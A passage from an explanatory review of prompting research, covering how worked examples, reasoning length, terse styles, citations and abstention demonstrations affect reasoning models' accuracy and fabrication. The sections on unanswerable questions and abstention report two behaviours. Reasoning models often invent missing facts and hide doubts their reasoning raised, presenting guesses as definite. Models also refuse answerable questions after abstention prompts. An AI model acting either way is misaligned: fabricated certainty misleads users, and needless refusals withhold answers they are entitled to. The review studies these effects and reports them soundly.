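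Choosing the demonstrations with the most reasoning steps, as Fu and colleagues did in 2022, made little difference. On GSM8K, two Qwen2.5 models scored about 0.2 points higher with four or six such demonstrations than with none. On MATH, nearly every method of choosing demonstrations did worse than using none.

The standard demonstrations might be too basic for these models, so Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. One R1 solution takes more than 200 words to work out how long two people need to finish a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places 2, so together they need 60 minutes. R1 restates the question, plans the calculation and rereads a phrase to check its meaning. The solution is verbose in much the same way as the longer library answer, although it also includes checks.

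On mathematics, these fuller demonstrations generally did better than eight standard ones, but they rarely beat the instruction alone. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which did better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with no demonstrations.

Some weaker models still gained clearly from demonstrations, including Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B, which fits the older results. However, Cheng and colleagues define a strong model as one that does better without demonstrations than with them, so their conclusion about strong models is partly true by definition. The list of models that meet the definition is more informative. It includes Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a model need not be large to do better without demonstrations.

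### Do strong models ignore the examples?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the content of demonstrations. Accuracy usually changed little when they replaced half the words with "XXX". They also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it writes each token, and found that Qwen2.5-7B gave little weight to the demonstrations. However, attention weights are only indirect evidence of what influences an answer.

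Other results in the same paper don't fit this conclusion. Adding eight demonstrations barely changed how many GSM8K questions Llama-3.1-8B missed, but it changed many of the model's answers. The model missed 91 questions under both prompts, 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them.

Demonstrations sharply reduced performance on tasks outside mathematics. The table covers CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, and two parts of the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

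| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, none | Qwen2.5-7B, with examples | Qwen2.5-72B, none | Qwen2.5-72B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.9% | 25.1% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 60.1% | 16.1% | 84.7% | 41.6% |
| LSAT reading | 71.8% | 3.7% | 84.2% | 36.9% |

A model that ignored its examples would not lose this much accuracy. Cheng and colleagues report repetitive and illogical outputs, especially from smaller models. A score of 3.7% on multiple-choice questions is far below chance, so the model probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time. These figures are better evidence that a few-shot prompt can disrupt a model's output than that the reasoning in the examples misled the model.

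### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a demonstration

Reasoning models can lose accuracy even when the examples are long, correct and closely related to the question. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025, a set of American competition math problems. For each test question, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved problems to the prompt, with R1's full reasoning.

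Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. One demonstration lowered it by about 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA, and three lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4 to 8% on GPQA. An unfamiliar writing style is unlikely to be the reason, because the R1-Distill models had been trained on R1's reasoning.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways demonstrations cause errors. In the first, a model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies its steps. One retrieved example used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The test problem used the same eight digits but asked about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

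Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake because the model skipped the rules for divisibility, but the conclusion is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if its two sums of alternating digits differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even because the total is even, so it is either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but the four smallest digits already add up to 10. The model therefore copied a correct step without justifying it, which is less serious than copying a false one.

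In the second kind of error, the example contains a useful method but the model fails to apply it. One example handled a rule about neighbours by listing every forbidden pair. The test problem involved 16 chairs in a row, and no occupied chair could have occupied chairs on both sides. Listing the neighbouring chairs would have shown that the rule forbids three people in adjacent chairs. The model instead treated the rule as forbidding any two people from sitting next to each other.

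These cases illustrate how the errors arise, but they don't show how much of the overall loss each kind accounts for.

### Turning the example into advice

A demonstration can affect an answer at two points, which Wang and colleagues write as:

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the question, D the demonstrations, z the model's reasoning and y its answer. The first factor is the chance that the model writes that reasoning, and the second is the chance that it draws that answer from it. The researchers first tried removing the demonstrations before the model wrote its answer, so that they could affect the answer only through the reasoning. This did better than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration but worse than a prompt with none.

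Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also keeps the example's solution away from the model while it reasons about the new question:

1. The model compares the two questions. For the chairs problem, it could note that both involve neighbours in a row, but that one forbids pairs and the other forbids threes.
2. It reads the example's reasoning alongside this comparison and writes down which methods carry over, such as listing the forbidden patterns.
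3. It reasons about the new question using only this advice.
4. It writes the final answer from the question and its new reasoning.

A longer version, I2S+, then has the model suggest changes to its reasoning, review the suggestions and revise. The table compares both versions with direct answering and with a vote among 32 answers, neither of which uses examples.

| Model and test | Direct | I2S | I2S+ | Vote among 32 |
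|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0% | 40.3% | 42.4% | 41.9% |

I2S+ beat direct answering in all six rows, but voting beat I2S+ in four of them. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the example. The scores in the I2S+ column are also somewhat optimistic, because they use whichever number of revisions worked best for each model and test. On open-ended general questions, I2S+ lowered the 7B model's score from 51.3% to 49.3%.

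### Reasoning models that improve with more examples

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, improved steadily on mathematics as the number of demonstrations increased from 16 to as many as 128. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning mode, lost accuracy. The reasoning models' gains differ from the results so far, which suggest giving such models few examples or none.

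The published scores for two other reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-5.2, are less regular. The scores cover two MATH topics and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
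| gpt-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| gpt-5.2, number theory | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| gpt-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-14B improved in geometry only with 128 examples, and its score on DetectiveQA fell. In contrast, gpt-5.2 gained 5 points on DetectiveQA but did not improve in geometry. Reasoning before answering did seem to matter, as turning off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode lowered its accuracy with 128 geometry examples from 73.1% to 65.8%.

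Chung and colleagues also tested whether the models used the reasoning in the examples. They kept every question and final answer but replaced the reasoning in all the later examples with the reasoning from the first, so it no longer matched their questions. This did not lower accuracy with 16 geometry examples, but with 128 it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-14B. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned procedures from the examples.

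However, most of the smaller model's gain did not depend on those procedures. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 67.0% with matching reasoning and to 65.8% with mismatched reasoning, so the gain with mismatched reasoning was about 87% as large. For Qwen3-14B, it was about half as large.

The order of the examples also had a large effect. Chung and colleagues used a second model to turn each demonstration into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A list of demonstrations then traces a path, and the sharpness of each turn is the angle:

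θ = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

Here u is the move from one example to the next, and v is the move after that. With the same 16 geometry examples, gpt-5.2 scored 80.4% when the path turned gently and 72.7% when it turned sharply. This gap of nearly 8 points is larger than any difference between 16 and 128 examples in the table above.

### Do these results conflict?

The last two studies both tested Qwen3-8B, so different models can't fully explain why they disagree. But their baselines differ: Wang and colleagues compared one to three examples with none, while the tables from Chung and colleagues start at 16. A rise in accuracy between 16 and 128 examples doesn't show that 128 are better than none. Accuracy could fall with the first few examples and recover as more are added.

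How the researchers chose the examples may matter even more. Wang and colleagues picked the problems most similar to each test question. When Chung and colleagues tried this on their reasoning tasks, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar ones and the original, unselected set. One test question asks about a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 60 and 80. The example retrieved for it also has right triangles, but it relies on 60-degree angles that the test triangle doesn't have. This is much like the copying problem Wang and colleagues describe. Similar examples did help on a task that only required sorting banking questions into categories.

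The examples also differed in style, with Wang and colleagues using R1's long reasoning and Chung and colleagues mostly using the solutions that came with the datasets. In a separate test, models did better with their own solutions than with the datasets', even when their own were incorrect. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.6% in geometry with 16 dataset solutions and 35.6% with 16 of its own that had reached wrong answers. Solutions from a stronger model were not reliably better than a model's own. With 32 number theory examples, Qwen3-8B scored 89.6% using the stronger model's solutions and 87.4% using its own. With 128 examples, it scored 81.2% using the stronger model's solutions and 88.5% using its own.

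Finally, AIME problems are harder than most of those in MATH, and disrupting a model's reasoning probably lowers its accuracy more on hard problems. The two studies' results are therefore compatible. A few long solutions to deceptively similar problems can hurt a reasoning model on hard questions, while a large and varied set of ordinary solutions can help it on easier ones. Neither study varied the wordiness of the examples while keeping their problems and methods the same.

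### Answering the example instead of the question

Long examples can also make a model lose track of which question to answer. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* measured this in Ministral 3 8B, a small Mistral model, on problems from MATH-500. The examples were correct solutions the model had written earlier. One set came from random problems. The other set was longer and came from problems the model had solved on only some attempts, chosen for their similarity to the test question.

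| Demonstrations | Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Gave an example's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 longer | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 longer | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

One long example lowered accuracy as much as three shorter ones of the same total length. With three long examples, nearly two-thirds of the responses gave the answer to an example question instead of the question asked. Accuracy among the remaining responses was about 74% (26.5 / 35.7), so confusion between questions explains most, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

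In the same study's test with paraphrased problems, one copy of the example raised accuracy well above the no-example baseline. A few more copies helped slightly, and accuracy fell below the baseline only with still more copies.

Not every small model loses as much accuracy as Ministral. Three random demonstrations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.2% to 79.8% but raised that of Google's Gemma 4 E4B from 67.7% to 77.9%. Gemma's gain is probably another effect of format, because its score without demonstrations rose from 67.7% to 91.1% when the researchers had a different model extract the final answers from its failed responses.

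The same three models also answered HotpotQA's factual questions, with the relevant passages supplied. Demonstrations lowered accuracy slightly for Qwen3 (38.0% to 37.6%) and Gemma (33.8% to 32.6%) and raised it for Ministral (23.1% to 27.1%). Ministral's verbose answers often contained the right answer but failed the exact-match test, so the examples may have helped by making its answers shorter. The evaluation did not count false claims.

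### Extra context and shorter reasoning

*Reasoning Shift* measured how extra context shortens reasoning by comparing questions asked alone with the same questions asked after an unrelated problem in the same chat. The second layout resembles a prompt with one demonstration, except that the earlier problem wasn't chosen to help with the later one. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, second | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, second |
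|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 | 4,722 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,638 | 1,353 | 84.1% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 | 4,476 | 78.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 | 3,334 | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 | 4,669 | 81.6% | 73.2% |

All five models reasoned much less, and their accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the effect on length was smaller, and Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned slightly longer than before. Putting long passages of Shakespeare before the question also shortened the reasoning, which lowered accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems.

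The models mostly shortened their checking of answers. On MATH-500, a preceding problem shortened the part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to the first candidate answer by 5.5% and the part after it by 21.1%. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the question, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text were added. With the added text, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

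Gemma 4 31B scored 72.7% on the olympiad problems alone and 67.0% when they followed the Shakespeare passages. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to check everything again, its score rose to 68.3% with the passages still in the prompt and 71.8% with them removed.

Shorter reasoning is not always worse. When Chung and colleagues increased the number of geometry examples from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's reasoning became 24% shorter and its accuracy rose by 7 points. Relevant examples may reduce the amount of reasoning a model needs, whereas unrelated text only makes it stop sooner. Wang and Reid compared answers with the same plan and also found that length alone had little benefit in most reasoning models.

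### Reasoning about questions with missing information

A model that reasons at length can invent facts without any example to copy. Suppose the library question from earlier leaves out the shelves and says only that readers borrow 15 of the books, then asks how many are left. The model should respond that the question doesn't give enough information. If it assumes the library started with 48 books, it has fabricated part of the problem.

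Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer or rested on a false premise. Others were mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information. Their main measure was recall:

recall = unanswerable questions the model declined to answer / all unanswerable questions

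Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B comes from Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models were worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. This was true even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 was more accurate than its chat version on questions that had answers. The reasoning models often made up information that was missing from the questions.

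A model can fail to decline by making a bare guess, so the measure is not a count of fabricated claims. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

More reasoning did not help s1.1 recognise unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped its reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then made it answer. As the limit rose, it answered more of the answerable problems correctly. But it recognised no more of the altered GSM8K problems as unanswerable, and it recognised fewer in another set of unanswerable arithmetic problems. R1-Distill showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

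The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. A model might write that a quantity was missing, then assume a value and present the result as definite. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it often rewards models for correct, definite answers. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several training stages, offers some support for this. The final stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify, made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

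These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025. The HalluWorld and PhantomBench results for newer models were also mixed.

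## How can examples be written to keep the accuracy and limit fabrication?

Worked examples can be much shorter than usual and keep most of the accuracy if they include the necessary steps. Examples with answers that cite a supplied passage make a model's statements somewhat better supported. Examples with refusals to answer reduce false answers a little, but they also make models refuse more questions they could have answered. Researchers have tested short examples mainly for accuracy, and examples with citations or refusals mainly on questions about a supplied text, so no single study shows that one style both keeps the accuracy and limits fabrication.

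### Shorter steps

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, a limit they did not enforce. They also wrote demonstrations in this style by hand. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some away and now has 12. An ordinary worked answer takes six numbered sentences to find how many he gave away, while the terse one is "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8".

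The table compares the terse demonstrations with Wei and colleagues' originals. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

| Task | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, terse | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ordinary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| Dates | 90.2% (76) | 88.1% (30) | 87.0% (173) | 89.7% (31) |
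| Sports | 95.9% (29) | 98.3% (15) | 93.2% (189) | 97.3% (14) |
| Coin | 100% (52) | 100% (17) | 100% (135) | 100% (19) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that terse reasoning matches or beats ordinary reasoning, but it roughly doubled the error rate on GSM8K, from 4.6% to 8.9% for GPT-4o and from 4.2% to 8.6% for Claude. Terse reasoning still kept most of the benefit, as accuracy was only 53.3% and 64.6% when the demonstrations gave just the answer. On the sports task, which depends on facts about athletes, both models did better with terse reasoning. With the ordinary sports demonstrations, GPT-4o wrote 29 tokens and Claude wrote 189, so models differ in how closely they copy the length of demonstrations.

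Removing the demonstrations did much more harm to the terse style than to ordinary reasoning. With only the five-word instruction, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 84.4% for GPT-4o and 65.5% for Claude, 3.6 points above Claude's score with no reasoning. The answers also grew to about 75 tokens. Without demonstrations, ordinary reasoning lost 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Claude. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained little of this shorthand. Demonstrations therefore still help when the prompt writer wants a style the model would not use by default.

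Terse reasoning worked less well for small models, lowering accuracy on GSM8K by 8 to 27 points in four models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

The kind of shorthand also matters. In *Sketch-of-Thought*, Aytes, Baek and Hwang (2025) compared several terse styles on 15 datasets with seven models, using demonstrations written in each style. Besides five-word steps, they tried a 45-word limit on the whole chain of thought and notations they call sketches. An arithmetic sketch lists the quantities with their units and then calculates. A factual sketch links key terms, so the reasoning for a question about the currency used in Seoul is written "Seoul → South Korea → Won". The table shows averages across the seven models, again with output tokens in brackets.

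| Questions | Ordinary | Five-word steps | 45-word limit | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.0% (219) | 69.2% (66) | 76.6% (90) | 78.0% (78) |
| Linked facts | 77.9% (171) | 78.3% (49) | 78.5% (68) | 80.5% (46) |
| Commonsense | 88.5% (193) | 86.2% (45) | 81.2% (59) | 87.6% (39) |
| Medicine | 67.7% (294) | 61.1% (60) | 59.7% (76) | 66.4% (77) |

On mathematics questions, sketches were only slightly longer than five-word steps but nearly 9 points more accurate, so the content of a short step matters more than its length. On questions that link several facts, every terse style did at least as well as ordinary reasoning. This is encouraging for factual prompts, but Aytes and colleagues graded only the final answers and did not count false statements.

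The paper's claim that sketches improve accuracy on mathematics held for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, but the average fell by 2 points, mostly because two Llama models lost 6 and 8 points. Results varied even more in medicine, where GPT-4o fell from 75.2% to 46.3% with five-word steps while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained slightly. A terse style therefore needs testing on the model that will use it.

*Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that limiting the length of each step may lead a model to write more steps. The token counts above show that any such increase didn't cancel the savings on these tasks. The savings were smaller in programming. Yang (2025), in *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 300 real software problems and found that five-word steps used 55% as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, with over 90% of the code quality on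 the main measures. Yang attributes the smaller saving to the complexity of the tasks, but the token count also included the code, which terser reasoning can't shorten.

Newer models may need less help to be concise. In *DRT* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 97 tokens when a prompt without demonstrations asked for concise reasoning. Asking instead for an unfamiliar dense notation raised accuracy by 0.9 points but used a third more tokens. Reasoning models respond less predictably. *SEER* (2025) found that asking for conciseness usually shortened their chains of thought only a little, and the effect varied by model and dataset. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which has a built-in control for reasoning length and cut its reasoning by more than half on one programming test. Such a control, where a model has one, is probably a better tool than terse wording in the prompt.

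Practical advice for reasoning models is less settled. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling these models to think hard but also warns that longer thinking makes hallucination more likely. It reports that chain-of-thought prompts lowered reasoning models' performance on cognitive psychology tasks.

### Steps that cite a passage

Terse steps reduce the number of claims, but they don't make the remaining claims true. When the prompt includes documents, the demonstrations can show the model how to tie each claim to one of them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave ChatGPT five Wikipedia passages per question and told it to cite passages for every statement. They then varied the number of demonstrations, which also cited passages. Their main measure of support was:

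citation recall = statements fully supported by their cited passages / all statements

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a statement. The questions were factual but ambiguous, with several correct short answers each, so the first column of results gives the share of those answers that appeared in the response.

| Demonstrations | Correct answers included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
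|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |

One demonstration reduced the share of statements without full support from about 31% to 25%. Gao and colleagues write that demonstrations did not affect correctness, but correctness fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points, more than the 0.6-point standard deviation they report for repeated runs. A statement without full support can still be true, so the share of such statements does not measure fabrication directly. The software that judged support agreed with human annotators on 85% of statements.

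A model can copy the citation format from its examples and still fail to support its claims. LLaMA-13B, an untuned model, had a citation recall of only 10.6% after seeing two demonstrations with citations. High citation scores can also come with poor answers. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top passage as the response, citation recall was 98.7%, but the response included only 18.9% of the correct answers. *C²-Cite* (2026) also found that a system with high citation scores sometimes gave worse answers than competing systems.

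Models may also cite whichever documents come first. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), requiring a citation format led to more and better citations. But on a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, the models cited only the first two documents 82% of the time. Demonstrations that cite later documents might counter this tendency, although the paper does not include a test of this.

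Choosing among several answers had a larger effect on citation recall than adding demonstrations. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. This raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8% and left correctness almost unchanged, but required generating four times as much text.

Demonstrations that cite sources are risky when the prompt contains no documents. A model that imitates them has nothing to cite, so its answer may falsely state that it consulted a source, as in the Walter Matthau example.

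### Examples that decline to answer

A demonstration can also show the model what to do when a fact is missing. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested this with 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 614 questions, the models had to copy the relevant words from a radiology report or mark the question as unanswerable. A quarter of the questions had no answer in the report.

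Sinha and McDonald added an unanswerable demonstration to two answerable ones. Its question was about stones in the gallbladder, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder. The demonstration marked the question as unanswerable and explained that the report did not mention the information.

With this addition, false answers fell from 17.1% to 14.3% of the unanswerable questions, while needless refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.2% of the answerable ones. Models withdrew roughly three good answers for every false one, and the quality of the answers they still gave did not change. Needless refusals rose in 12 of the 13 models, but false answers fell in only seven.

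Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often questions are unanswerable. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the published rates imply that the demonstration prevents 2.8 × u false answers per 100 questions and adds 3.7 × (1 − u) needless refusals. It is worth using if a false answer does more harm than this many needless refusals:

3.7 × (1 − u) / (2.8 × u)

The result is about 25 when 5% of the questions are unanswerable, 4 when 25% are, and 1.3 when 50% are. This assumes the two rates stay the same as the mix of questions changes.

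The experiment used only one unanswerable demonstration, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of having a third demonstration. The demonstration's explanation was also generic, and one that named the mismatch between the gallbladder and the bile duct might have taught the models to refuse more selectively.

Instructions to abstain also reduce the number of correct answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, built a test in which a quarter of the questions could not be answered from the supplied passage or, by their estimate, from what the model had learned in training. On one set of factual questions, an instruction to abstain when necessary lowered the share of all questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly from 50.0% to 38.4%, and the share for Llama 2 7B from 50.0% to 20.5%. Many needless refusals came when the passage was irrelevant but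 the model could have answered from its training.

Some tests can't detect whether a model also abstains on questions it could answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction without demonstrations was enough to make GPT-4o abstain on all 100 questions, while GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. But abstaining was the right response to every question, so a model that always refused would have had a perfect score.

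Sinha and McDonald found a better tradeoff between false answers and needless refusals by comparing models. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. Without any demonstrations, this lowered the false-answer rate by 4 points and raised needless refusals by only 1 point. However, the method requires 13 model calls per question, and the models that gave false answers most often got most of the benefit.

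### Long reasoning and a short answer

Prompt writers can also keep the full reasoning in each example and follow it with a separate answer that gives only the conclusion and the facts it depends on. Readers are shown only this answer, so they see fewer unnecessary claims. The reasoning still comes before the answer, the order in which Ye and Durrett found fewer false explanations. But an invented fact in the reasoning can still lead to a wrong conclusion, and hiding the reasoning makes that error harder to find.

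The separation is more useful if the final answer depends on checked evidence instead of the whole chain of thought. In *ReaRAG*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 9 billion weights to alternate between reasoning and searching. The final answer is then generated from a separate prompt that contains the question, the searches and their results, but not the reasoning. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts, accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 25.5% for the original model after a single search. The separation may account for little of this gain, because the new model was also trained differently and searched repeatedly. The method also relies on about 20,000 training examples rather than demonstrations in a prompt. The Insight-to-Solve method described earlier applies a similar idea to prompts by replacing an example's solution with advice drawn from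 it.

Any limit on the delivered answer should leave room for correcting a false premise, and one of the demonstrations could include such a correction.

### A verbose example rewritten

The verbose Bach answer from the first section reads: "Johann Sebastian Bach was a German composer who worked in Leipzig from 1723 and died there in 1750. Ludwig van Beethoven was born in Bonn in 1770, twenty years after Bach's death. The answer is no."

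Suppose the prompt now includes two short biographies, labelled Passage A and Passage B. The answer could become: "Passage A: Bach died in 1750. Passage B: Beethoven was born in 1770, after Bach's death. The answer is no."

The new version has the same two steps, but it uses 20 words instead of 36 and two outside facts instead of seven. A reader can check both facts in the passages.

| Original wording | Change | Reason |
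|---|---|---|
| "was a German composer" | Removed | The conclusion doesn't depend on it, and a model may copy the pattern for people it knows little about |
| "who worked in Leipzig from 1723" | Removed | A job's location and starting year are details a model is likely to guess for an obscure person |
| "died there in 1750" | Kept the year, removed the place and added the passage label | The conclusion needs only the year |
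| "was born in Bonn in 1770" | Kept the year, removed the place and added the passage label | The conclusion needs only the year |
| "twenty years after Bach's death" | Shortened to "after Bach's death" | The order of the dates matters, but the exact gap is an unnecessary calculation |

A second demonstration could use a question about an organist whose biography gives no date of birth: "Passage A: Bach died in 1750. Passage B does not give the organist's date of birth. The passages do not settle the question." This answer names the missing fact, so it gives a reason for declining and not just a stock refusal. If the prompt has no passages, the passage labels should be removed, which leaves an answer close to the terse Bach one. These rewrites follow from the evidence above, but no study has tested them.

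### A small test

A practitioner can compare these styles with a fixed set of questions:

1. Collect 100 factual questions that need at least two steps, with passages that contain the answers. Make a second version of each by deleting one necessary fact from its passages. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of their unanswerable questions in a similar way.
2. Write the same three demonstrations in terse, verbose and citing styles. For a fourth prompt, replace one citing demonstration with an unanswerable version of the same problem, so that the number of demonstrations stays the same. Add a fifth prompt with instructions only.
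3. Run every question with every prompt, and save the full output and its length.
4. Mark the final answers to the answerable questions as right or wrong.
5. Separately, list every factual claim in each response and check it against the passages, then against outside sources. Report the number of false claims as well as factual precision.
6. For both versions of the questions, record whether the model answered, refused or hedged.

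If the application also involves arithmetic, those questions need a separate set and a separate score.

The saved outputs matter because models don't always follow the requested style. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time when told to show no working. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, chain of thought seemed to add 2.7 points over a prompt that asked for a direct answer, but it added 16.0 points over forcing the model to answer directly. A prompt labelled "terse" or "no reasoning" can therefore give a misleading result if nobody checks what the model wrote.

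Hedges need their own category because the way they are counted can change which system looks best. *MARO* (2026) tested systems on questions about Korean policy reports. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions but also refused 18 of 90 answerable ones. Another never clearly refused. It usually admitted that the information was missing and then offered something related, so it looked reliable only if hedges counted as refusals. A language-model judge matched human labels for refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, while simple rules matched them in 67, so a person should check at least a sample of these labels.

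A test of this size will miss small differences. Suppose two styles give different results on 20 of the 100 answerable questions, with the first style right on 12 of them and the second on the other 8. The first is 4 points more accurate, but if the styles were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. A hundred questions could reveal a loss as large as GPT-4o's 29 points in medicine, but not one as small as the 4 points lost with terse reasoning on GSM8K.
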